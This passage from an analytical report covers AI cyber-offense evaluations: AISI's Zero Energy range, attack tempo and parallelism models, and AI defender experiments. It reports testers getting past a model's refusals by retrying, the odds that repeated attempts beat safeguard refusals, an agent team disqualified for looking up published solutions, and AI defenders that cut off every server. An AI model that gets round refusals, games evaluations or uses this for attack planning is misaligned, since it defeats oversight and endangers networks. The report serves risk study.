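AISI meant the agent to start outside the protected part of the network, with a connection but no login credentials. A configuration mistake gave the models more access. According to Zorz, they could reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine. They still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold in the network.

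The mistake limits what the result shows about breaking in. It matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where the agent also starts after initial access. Zero Energy is still the harder test, with stronger controls and no planted path, although AISI cannot say precisely how much harder. AISI plans to give the next version two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, to measure entry and later movement separately.

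The configuration mistake in this network is a problem because it let the models skip a stage that AISI wanted to test. The result shouldn't be dismissed just because the designers didn't intend the flaw. Attackers exploit similar mistakes at real companies, and a range without a planted path can only be solved through unintended flaws.

#### Safeguards and other conditions

AISI tested all three models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The success counts therefore show what the models could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards or had access to a version without them, not what an ordinary user could do with the public version. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI has a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users and still monitors its use.

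The Decoder reports that testers in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 also disabled the system-level safeguards on the American models. Disabling safeguards makes less difference to how well a test reflects real use for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can often remove a model's training to refuse and can run it without an outside filter. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's narrow tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model.

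Some of the network's defences were weaker than its designers wanted. A set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that installed every update promptly would have been better protected. Many companies are slower, so the missing updates do not make the range unrealistic, but "hardened" here does not mean fully up to date.

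According to Zorz, AISI thinks the models could do better with an improved scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for this network, but it is less clearly true of attacks on real companies, which may have defences that Zero Energy lacked.

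#### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which shows that it is reliable on that network but not that it would get into 12 different hardened networks. All the runs attacked the same systems, so any weakness the model found in one run was present in the others. Incalmo's successes and failures also clustered by network. Testing the model on a second hardened network would be more informative than running it another 12 times on Zero Energy.

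Zero Energy may also exaggerate the difference between models. In Irregular's scenario tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about twice as often as Sol. On Zero Energy, Sol had a 0% success rate, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its completed runs. A model that can barely overcome one network's obstacles may pass every time, while a slightly weaker model never does. A set of networks of varying difficulty would give a more gradual scale.

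At the top of that scale, Zero Energy is already close to saturation. Removing the planted path made the test more realistic, but it did not keep the test difficult for long. The two Astra models can no longer be told apart by their success counts, only by speed and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking about a third as long as the other. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

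### What ranges capture and what they omit

The main advantage of a range is that the agent must build on its own results and choose which systems are worth attacking. Completing a range attack therefore tests orchestration much more directly than an exploit benchmark does, and the open-weight results suggest that ranges can reveal weaknesses that narrow tasks miss.

Ranges also make it easier to set a capability threshold, because they show more directly whether a model can finish an attack, at least on networks like the simulated one.

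It is harder to say how many real networks resemble the simulated one. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines. AISI itself calls the lack of cloud services unusual today, because most organisations rely on them, often to check who is logging in. This is a large gap, since several of the attackers in Anthropic's reports went after cloud systems. The range also lacks the forgotten accounts and old software that build up in a company over the years. Thesis9 points out that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

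Zero Energy has no real users either. At Marlock, the attack began when somebody in the sales department opened a file. Employees also reuse passwords, share documents too widely and approve requests they should refuse. An agent on Zero Energy can't exploit any of this behavior, but there is also no employee who might notice something odd and call the IT department. Irregular's private scenarios include some simulated employees, but the designers decide how careless or alert those employees are.

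The goal is also narrower than that of a real attack. On Zero Energy, the agent succeeds once it gains administrator control of the research section. A thief would still have to find the files worth taking and get them out, and an extortionist would have to do enough damage to make the company pay. Zero Energy's success counts do not cover this work, which could take GTG-1002's agents hours.

The largest omission is an active defender. In April, AISI said it planned to use ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, so the agents faced some resistance, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, closed accounts or disconnected machines. The result therefore doesn't show whether the Astra models could avoid detection, or keep their access once someone had noticed them. The NCSC found that AI-run attacks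 in the real world were noisy, a weakness that has little effect on whether an attack succeeds in these ranges.

Without a defender, speed also matters little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and it would have counted as the same success at half or twice that duration. On a company network that people were monitoring, the time taken could determine whether the attack succeeded.

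## Operational tempo: speed against the clock and against defenders

Operational tempo is how fast a campaign advances in clock time, judged against how fast defenders respond. Suppose an attacker at Marlock Pumps needs fifteen hours to get from the sales laptop to the design server. That is slow if the IT department disconnects the laptop within two hours, but fast if nobody reads the alerts until Monday. A model's tempo therefore varies with the defenders it faces.

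### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Evaluation results contain several numbers that sound like speed.

| Quantity | What it measures | Where evaluators report it |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert time | How long a skilled person would need | Time horizons, and the 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones |
| Tokens used | How much text the model reads and writes | Most of AISI's range results |
| Clock time to the goal | Hours from the start of an attempt to success | Zero Energy, and a few research papers |
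| Time left before defenders act | How long the attacker can continue before someone stops the attack | Almost nowhere |

For a long time AISI's range results gave only the first two. In its comparison of seven models, for example, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence of progress, but a defender can't use it to work out how many hours an attack would take. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, points out that AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview gave no timings.

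Tokens also can't be converted simply into hours. MalwareTech puts the speed of the leading models at 30 to 400 tokens per second. If a model wrote all 100 million tokens of a range attempt one after another at those speeds, it would take about three days to five and a half weeks. Real attempts are much shorter, probably because most of the tokens are text that the model rereads at each turn, which servers process far more quickly. But an agent that waits an hour for a network scan to finish uses almost no tokens in that time.

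### Fifteen hours on Zero Energy

AISI published clock times for Zero Energy, its hardened network with no planted path. The times and costs below are from Constantin, and the last column is their ratio.

| Result | Clock time | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | $168 | $10.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5 hours 18 minutes | About $50 | About $9.40 |
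| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | $429 | $10.10 |

All three results come to roughly $10 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in about a third of the time at a similar hourly cost, so it probably did less work to reach the goal rather than the same work on faster servers. This inference is rough because the two models may have different token prices.

An attacker can also pay for speed. OpenAI's fast mode would in theory halve GPT-6 Astra's median time to about 21 hours and double the cost to about $860. The actual time saved would be smaller, because fast mode doesn't speed up scans or slow replies from the target.

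Most headlines used the five-hour figure, which came from the fastest of twelve runs. The median is a better estimate of how long a single attempt would take.

Some news coverage also compared those five hours with the five months that AISI spent building Zero Energy. Thesis9 explains that this is a mistake because it compares building the test with passing it. AISI spent those months designing, building and securing a network, which an attacker doesn't have to do. The right comparison would be with skilled people attacking the same network from the same starting point. There is an estimate of human time for The Last Ones, but the April report gave no clock times to compare with it.

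### A race between attack and containment

How much fifteen hours matters depends on what the defenders do in the meantime. A simple model can make this more precise. Let the attacker take *a* hours on average to reach the goal, and let the defenders take *d* hours on average to contain the attack, which includes the time they need to notice it. Assume that both times are random and follow exponential distributions. Then, however long the race has already lasted, the attacker's chance of finishing in the next minute is proportional to 1/*a* and the defenders' chance is proportional to 1/*d*. The attacker's share of the total gives the chance of winning:

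P(attacker finishes first) = (1/*a*) / (1/*a* + 1/*d*) = *d* / (*a* + *d*)

The table applies this to three cases. The attack times of 15 and 5 hours are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median and fastest times on Zero Energy, and the containment times are invented.

| Average attack time | Average containment time | Chance the attacker finishes first | Same, if the attack always takes its average time |
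|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 24 hours | 62% | 54% |
| 5 hours | 24 hours | 83% | 81% |
| 15 hours | 2 hours | 12% | 0.06% |

The last column is there because the exponential assumption is doubtful. That assumption implies that many attacks finish very quickly, but an attack across a network has time-consuming stages that the attacker can't skip. If the Zero Energy runs had followed an exponential distribution with a median of 15.4 hours, there would have been only about a 6% chance that all twelve took more than five hours. At the other extreme, an attack that always takes exactly *a* hours succeeds with probability *e*^(−*a*/*d*). The two assumptions give similar results when the defenders take a day. When the defenders take two hours, the attacker wins one race in eight under the exponential assumption, but only about one in 1,800 if the attack time is fixed.

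The model also assumes that both sides start at the same moment, that neither reacts to the other, and that the attacker would always succeed if left alone. That last condition held for the Astra models on Zero Energy but would not hold for most AI models on most networks. The model also treats containment as final. MalwareTech describes real cases as a chase, in which the defenders wipe one machine after the attacker has used stolen credentials to move to another, or the attacker returns later because nobody changed those credentials.

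Even so, the model shows a difference that AISI's success counts don't. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. If defenders take 24 hours on average, and we use the medians as averages, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish before the defenders about 61% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 36%.

It also suggests that speed matters most when attackers and defenders take similar amounts of time. Premise 1, which includes tempo among the things that determine harm, is therefore strongest in those cases. Halving the attack time from 15 hours to 7.5 raises the attacker's chance of success by about 9 points if the defenders take two hours, 15 points if they take a day, and only 3 points if they take ten days. A company that needs ten days to respond is in nearly as much danger from a slow model as from a fast one.

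### How long real attacks and responses take

The best-known figures come from security companies and mostly describe the attackers. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the average time criminal attackers take to get from their first foothold to a second machine or a more privileged account. MalwareTech reports that the average was 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest case CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. CybExer's *Cyber Range Specs* (2026) cites a figure from another company, Mandiant, that attackers can hand off access inside a compromised network in as little as 22 seconds. CybExer sells training ranges and uses this extreme case to introduce them.

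These breakout times are not directly comparable with the AI timings because the starting points, end points and targets all differ. Breakout time covers one early move. Zero Energy's 15.4 hours cover the takeover of the protected part of a hardened network, and the FBI's figure of under three hours for some AI-run intrusions begins earlier, with the choice of target, and ends at administrator-level access. A direct comparison would misleadingly make AI look far slower than ordinary criminals. MalwareTech looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times between AI and human attackers but found none.

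Breakout times were also falling steadily before the first popular chatbots appeared in late 2022. CrowdStrike seems to suggest that AI explains the more recent decline. MalwareTech finds little evidence for this, and something else must have caused at least the earlier part of the decline.

Very fast attacks are older still. In 2003 a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. MalwareTech argues that language models are among the slowest ways to automate anything. By this account, "machine speed" concerns the few parts of an attack that people still do by hand, mainly gaining privileges and moving between machines. Cyber ranges test those parts, so tempo still matters in evaluations, but for a narrower set of tasks.

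Later evidence has weakened other parts of the essay, which dates from September 2026. It relied on Mythos Preview's seven failures in ten attempts at an undefended network, and estimated that a successful attack would cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several people. Ten weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every attempt on a harder network, at a median cost of $168. The essay's claim that AI-run attacks are extremely rare is also hard to reconcile with the marked rise that the NCSC reported in November.

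MalwareTech is more persuasive about how slowly defenders respond. An alert has to reach the security team, who check that it is real and declare an incident. Other departments then discuss what to do before anyone disconnects machines and locks accounts. In many organisations the security team has no authority to do this, and the whole process can take days. Against the average attacker, defenders have 29 minutes to do all of it. This is one experienced investigator's account, not a measured average, and response times must vary widely between companies. Marlock would have to measure its own, for example by timing its response to an exercise in which testers start, as MalwareTech recommends, with control of an employee's computer.

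Defenders also race attackers to install security updates, and this race starts before any intrusion. If Marlock installs updates once a month and software makers release them evenly through the month, each flaw stays open for an average of about fifteen days after its fix appears. An attacker whose agent can study the fix and build an exploit in six hours has nearly all of that time to use it. An agent that needs one hour gains only five more hours out of roughly 360. Marlock could remove more than eleven of the fifteen days by updating every week, so its update schedule affects its exposure much more than the speed of the attacker's model does.

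### Speed and being noticed

The race model treats *a* and *d* as separate, but a fast attack may bring the defenders sooner. A fast-moving agent contacts more machines per minute and tries more wrong passwords, and monitoring software commonly looks for such bursts. A slower attacker can hide the same actions in ordinary traffic, but a longer stay gives someone more time to find the intrusion by chance or change a password the attacker needs.

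In the model, only the ratio of *a* to *d* affects the result. Cutting an attack from 15 hours to 5 therefore helps only if the containment time stays above a third of what it was, despite the extra noise. If defenders would normally take 24 hours to contain the attack, the break-even containment time is 8 hours. If the noise leads them to contain it in 2 hours, the fast attack succeeds 29% of the time, compared with 62% for the slower, quieter one.

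The best pace also depends on what the attacker wants. An extortionist may need only one night. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) suggests that AI systems that could automate campaigns lasting months may be only years away. In an espionage campaign of that length, staying undetected could easily matter more than finishing a week sooner.

A range without defenders can't show any of this, because *d* is infinite and the attacker wins at any speed. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, and nobody followed up the alerts on Zero Energy. An agent has no reason to be quiet in these conditions, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how noisy it would be if an attacker told it to stay hidden. It could then be quieter or noisier than the noisy attacks the NCSC has seen.

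Some evaluators now treat stealth as a separate ability. Irregular's scoring system for its scenarios gives operational security its own rating, which covers understanding the defences, avoiding them and adapting in real time. Evasion was the only group of Irregular's narrow tasks in which GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on its predecessor, so a model could become much faster at attacks without becoming harder to detect.

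Even without a defender in the range, a tester could record every alert that a normal company's software would raise. The time between the first serious alert and the agent reaching its goal would show how long a security team would have had to respond, which is most or all of the fourth quantity in the table above. It wouldn't show what the agent does when someone locks its stolen account partway through the attack.

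RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models in networks with active defenders, partly because RAND expects passive ranges to saturate soon. RAND also saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had left behind on a target. A company that doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion may therefore let the next attacker move faster.

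### AI defenders inside the range

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the kind of experiment RAND recommends. The researchers, most of them from the security company Alias Robotics, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own equipment. They read logs and watched traffic, and could block connections, stop programs, change credentials or isolate a machine.

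The researchers first used two networks from MHBench, the collection built by Singer and colleagues, and tried three arrangements: one defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of every machine. Each session lasted 60 minutes. The ranges in the second row cover both defender models and, for the larger network, three choices of which machine to defend.

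| Defence | 6 machines: flags taken | Time to first flag | 30 machines: flags taken | Time to first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 29 minutes | 20 of 30 | 22 minutes |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 38–53 minutes | 18–21 of 30 | 23–51 minutes |
| A defender on every machine | 0 | None taken | 0 | None taken |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 | None taken | 0 | None taken |

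The zeros are less decisive than they look, because the defenders mostly won by closing the way in before the attack got there. Without a defence, the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to take a first flag. The defenders finished their first round of protective changes in 3 to 15 minutes. They had administrator access from the start and knew how the network was laid out, while the attacker had to discover it. At Marlock, the attacker is already on the sales laptop at the start, and the defenders don't yet know they are under attack.

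On the larger network, the successful defenders blocked connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The attacker got nothing, but legitimate users would also have been shut out. No employees or customers were using the network, so the experiment counted this as complete success. In one session with a single defender, the agent locked itself out of the machine it was protecting.

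Small differences in the timings probably mean little. In two sessions, the only defender was on a database server that the attacker never reached. The attacker took 20 flags each time, as it did with no defence, but the first flag came after 26 minutes in one session and 51 in the other. A defender so far from the attacker's route can hardly explain the slower time, so much of the difference is likely to be ordinary variation between runs.

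The researchers then ran two more realistic exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, giving the defenders a 30-minute head start in each. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when they were defended. In a company network, an Opus 4.6 defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

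The most useful result on tempo is that the smaller defender failed on that company network despite detecting the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. It also removed malicious software that Opus had left alone, but it never changed the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out. Detection time alone would wrongly have ranked it above Opus, because the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence.

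The paper's summary reports that defenders cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%. This leaves out the smaller model's failure and the less effective arrangements, such as a single defender on one machine, which let the attacker take 60 to 70% of the flags. The one-hour limit also matters because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so an attacker with no flags after one hour might still have been in the early stages of its attack.

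Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the experiment to argue that only an equally fast defence can stop an attack at machine speed. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the experiment doesn't establish it, because it didn't compare the defenders with a human team or with an ordinary program that applied the same blocking rules automatically. Such a program could probably have done much of what the defenders did.

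### Whether defenders can match the speed

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* takes a more cautious view of AI defence. In it, Dave Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. As Martin reports, Chismon thinks defence often has no clear success state that an automated system could check. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad update or blocking rule can stop the business by itself, and Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between that and an attack.

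For this reason, Chismon argues, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In the race model, the need for human judgement sets a minimum for *d*, while *a* has no similar minimum. The servers that became unreachable in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* illustrate the problem.

MalwareTech's advice is a partial answer. When an alert is of a kind that is rarely false, such as one for the theft of stored credentials, a company can have its software disconnect the machine and lock the account at once, without AI or human approval. If the alert is wrong, an employee may lose an hour's work before the company reconnects the laptop, but an extortion attack across the whole network can't be undone. Most endpoint protection already includes this feature. Chismon's own framework, whose criteria for automation are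 reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, also allows for it. Isolating one sales laptop does well on most of these criteria, while cutting off every server does badly on several.

The two also seem to agree that adding AI to one step of the response may achieve little. Suppose Marlock's average of 24 hours includes 4 hours of checking alerts. If an AI system made the checking instant, the other 20 hours would remain, and the chance that a 15-hour attack finishes first would fall only from 62% to 57%. MalwareTech makes the same point with breakout times. If disconnecting and cleaning up takes 30 minutes, an attacker who needs 29 minutes still wins, even if the defender's system checks alerts in milliseconds.

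The British government is working on faster defence. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. Computer Weekly reports that, under the plan, agents would find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. This is largely consistent with Chismon's view that such agents are not ready to be relied on, since he expects them to take time and research. For now, he suggests low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems first among the ways AI could help. Hardening can be done before an attack, when a person still has time to check the changes.

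Restrictions on models may also slow defenders. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) says that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to live incidents, while their adversaries work without such limits. In the race model, a safeguard that doubled both the attack time and the containment time would leave the odds unchanged, but if the attacker avoided it by using an open-weight model, only the defenders would be slower.

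## Parallelism: many attempts and many targets at once

An attacker who cannot make a model work faster can still run more copies of it. The attacker can use the extra copies in three ways, and the model's success rate per run has different implications for each.

| Kind of parallelism | At Marlock Pumps | What a per-run success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at one target | Ten agents each try to get from the sales laptop to the design server | The chance that at least one succeeds, if the attempts are independent |
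| Several agents dividing one campaign | One agent maps the network while another tests passwords | Nothing, unless the tested run already used such a team |
| Many campaigns at once | Thirty agents attack Marlock and 29 other companies | The expected number of break-ins, if the test networks resemble the companies |

Attackers can combine them, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they ran several campaigns at once and split each among several instances of Claude.

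### Repeated attempts at one target

Testers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, an OpenAI paper about an early coding model. The tester makes *n* attempts, counts *c* successes, and works out how often a random selection of *k* attempts would contain only failures:

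pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten attempts, and 35 of those choices contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^3, gives 66%, which would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 30%. When the rate is estimated from a few runs, the result is too low on average, so Chen and colleagues use the other formula.

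Both formulas give uncertain estimates when the sample is small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the chance of at least one success in three attempts between 19% and 96%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, notes that the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts and an *n* that is reasonably large relative to *k*. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of *k* up to 100. With ten attempts and seven failures, any selection of eight must include a success, so the formula gives a meaningless pass@8 of 100%.

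A score of zero can understate a model's ability. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its estimated pass@*k* is zero for every *k*. But a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten about 60% of the time, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

Pass@*k* also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of *k* results, picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. Programmers often lack such an oracle, but attackers usually have one because an exploit either works or does not.

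#### When failures raise the alarm

Each attempt on a range starts with a fresh copy of the network, so earlier failures don't affect later attempts. At a real company, a failed attempt might lead someone to reset a password or disconnect a laptop, which would make the next attempt harder. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time and makes up to three attempts, one after another. If no one notices the failures, its chance of success is 66%. If each failure has a 50% chance of leading the company to close the route for good, the chance of success is 44%. If every failure leads the company to close the route, the second and third attempts can't succeed and the chance stays at 30%.

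An attacker could start all three attempts together, so that the first alarm comes too late to stop the others, but three agents at once would also be easier to detect. Fresh copies can also make the estimate too low, because they erase anything useful a failed attempt left behind, such as a map or a stolen password. RAND saw one model benefit from another's unfinished work. This benefit could outweigh the risk of detection on an unmonitored network, but pass@*k* is probably too optimistic on a well-monitored one.

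### Many targets at once

Suppose an attacker runs one campaign against each of 30 companies, and each campaign has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of break-ins is 30 × 0.1 = 3, whether or not the outcomes are related. But the chance of at least one break-in depends heavily on how they are related.

| How the outcomes are related | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
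|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 96% | 0.05% |
| Fully correlated, so all succeed or all fail | 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Three companies always fall and 27 never do | 3 | 100% | 0% |

Outcomes are correlated when companies share a weakness. If all 30 use the same product, an attacker may be able to enter every network through one flaw, and may lose that access everywhere once an update fixes it. GTG-50014, for instance, took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider. Outcomes are also correlated when all 30 campaigns depend on one AI account, because the AI company can disrupt them all by closing it.

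Correlation makes the attacker less likely to breach at least one company, but much more likely to breach a great many. A government that fears losing a whole sector should therefore worry most about the last column, which an average success rate does not measure.

The third row resembles a case where some targets are harder than others. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, tested agents on 20 small programs, each with one planted flaw. When the agents could not see the source code, they found and confirmed the flaw in 32.7% of runs, but they succeeded in all 15 runs on two of the programs and in none on seven others. Running more copies of the agents against those seven would probably have achieved little.

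Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern in programming. Their model solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If each attempt had had a 28.8% chance of success on every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them.

Averages hide similar differences in other security tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of the flags across eight MHBench networks. It took every flag on four of the smaller networks but only 8 of 25 on one of the larger ones. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in FrontierCyber, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top tier, Elite. The result on easy challenges matters for an attacker with a long list of poorly defended companies, while the Elite result matters for one trying to enter a single very secure organisation.

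For the same reason, the many-target calculation needs a success rate measured across varied networks rather than over repeated attempts on one range.

Attacks can be profitable even at a low success rate. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* describes an attacker who wants the largest total profit from many victims, no matter which ones. If an attempt costs $85, as AISI's did with Opus 4.6, each break-in costs an average of $850 in model use at a 10% success rate and $8,500 at 1%. The paper concludes that failures do little to constrain such an attacker. That seems too strong, because failures can expose the attacker's tools and accounts as well as cost money. AISI's ranges also begin after initial access, so an attacker with 30 targets would first need a foothold in each.

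### Teams of agents against single agents

David and Gervais compared teams of agents with single agents. They ran five arrangements on all 20 programs, with and without the source code, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, for 600 runs in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompt framework and spending cap per run. A run counted as a success only if the system identified the right kind of flaw and demonstrated it.

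The costs below come from multiplying the reported cost per confirmed flaw by the success rate.

| Arrangement | Success | Average cost of a run | Median time to a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 3 cents | 53 seconds |
| Three independent copies, best result kept | 64.2% | 9 cents | 112 seconds |
| Three agents that vote on the likeliest flaw | 45.8% | 10 cents | 98 seconds |
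| A planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | 4 cents | 111 seconds |
| A planner with a second, parallel branch | 51.7% | 8 cents | 169 seconds |

The arrangements had equal caps but spent different amounts. The three independent copies cost about three times as much as one agent, so their higher score reflects repeated attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 50.8% chance of success, should produce at least one success 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, most likely because the copies tended to fail on the same programs. Most of the gain came when the agents could not see the source code, where success rose from 33.3% to 53.3%.

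The fairest comparison in the table is between the independent copies and the voters, because they cost almost the same. The copies scored 18 points higher, so in this experiment the agents did worse when they communicated. But a single agent could work through its whole list of suspected flaws, while the voters could test only two and the main planner only one. Their low scores may therefore be due more to that limit than to teamwork. The programs were also tiny, mostly under 45 lines of code, so a team had little work to divide.

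#### Larger tasks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared Opus 4.6 working as a single agent, as a group of agents working separately, and as a team that could exchange messages. Each arrangement had about eight hours on a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags, and the best run of each took 14 verified flags. The team had reported 19 in a run that the researchers disqualified because it had looked up published solutions. The comparison held time equal but not spending, and it rests on very few runs. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams, warns that a single team run is only one sample, since the same team can behave quite differently from session to session.

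*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) found the opposite on CTF-type tasks. With GPT-5, a team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher than a single agent's, depending on the type of task. On reverse-engineering tasks, the time fell from 54–65 minutes with a single agent to 23–30 with a team. This does not necessarily lower the cost, because several agents may be running at once.

The two sets of results may differ because the teams handled mistakes differently. In *When LLMs Team Up*, a validator checked each idea and its objections shaped the next round, so the team could drop a bad hypothesis. The validators in David and Gervais's planner teams could only recheck the flaw the planner had already chosen. The chance to recover may therefore be what helped, and a good scaffold could also give that to a single agent. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that three single-agent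 designs ranked among the top six of 13 attack scaffolds on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, single agents used more tokens per call than most teams, since a team can split a long record among its members.

The comparison that best controls for spending comes from outside security. *AgentRadio* (2026) gave a team of Opus 4.6 agents a way to follow each other's progress during long tasks. The team solved 62.1% of the tasks at $19.45 per task, while taking the best of six independent single-agent runs solved 37.9% at $17.76. Teamwork clearly helped, at nearly equal cost. A network campaign has more separable work than a 40-line program, so it may be more like these tasks, but nobody appears to have run the same comparison on a cyber range.

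Coordination itself uses computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that, on general tasks, teams of independent agents did 58% more work than a single agent, teams with a central coordinator did 285% more, and teams with a hybrid design did 515% more. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore buy roughly four single-agent runs for the price of one centrally coordinated run.

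#### A live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ARTEMIS, a multi-agent scaffold, on a university network of about 8,000 hosts, with the university's permission. A supervising agent ran up to eight other agents at once, and 2.82 on average. The better of two ARTEMIS versions outscored nine of ten human professionals.

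ARTEMIS had shown almost no advantage on Cybench. With GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of the puzzles, while a simpler scaffold solved 45.9%. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 for the difficulty and severity of its findings, while the simpler scaffold scored 19.4 with the same model. This supports Premise 3, because the puzzle scores did not indicate such a gap.

It is less clear that parallel work caused the gap. Lin and colleagues counted the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, while the simpler scaffold stopped by itself in under two hours. ARTEMIS also kept notes and checked its findings before reporting them. It averaged fewer than three active agents, so its ability to keep going may have mattered more than the number of agents.

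### Limits outside the model

A success rate is only one part of an estimate of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from each kind of attack into four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

A per-run success rate informs the third factor. Parallelism mainly raises the second, the number of attempts. The experts the researchers consulted disagreed much more about quantities like this than about probabilities, perhaps partly because the number of attempts, unlike a probability, has no upper limit.

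The number of attempts was not the main reason that AI changed the risk in any of their nine scenarios. The explanations included a greater chance of detection by the police and a shortage of infrastructure. This seems to conflict with the intrusions of 2026, in which attackers gained most clearly from working on many targets. But the estimates came largely from language models simulating experts, and in the one scenario that people also assessed, the models' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than people's. The intrusions are better evidence, despite their likely bias towards large operations.

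Computing power does little to limit a well-funded group. Thirty campaigns at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would total about $5,000.

Account controls could matter more, because one company may see all the campaigns even if each victim sees only its own. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them. In its tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. But the failures could draw attention to the account, as they could on a monitored network. Attackers can avoid these controls by using stolen access keys or open-weight models. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025 and has measured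 smaller gaps since, so controls on the best closed models now delay attackers for less time.

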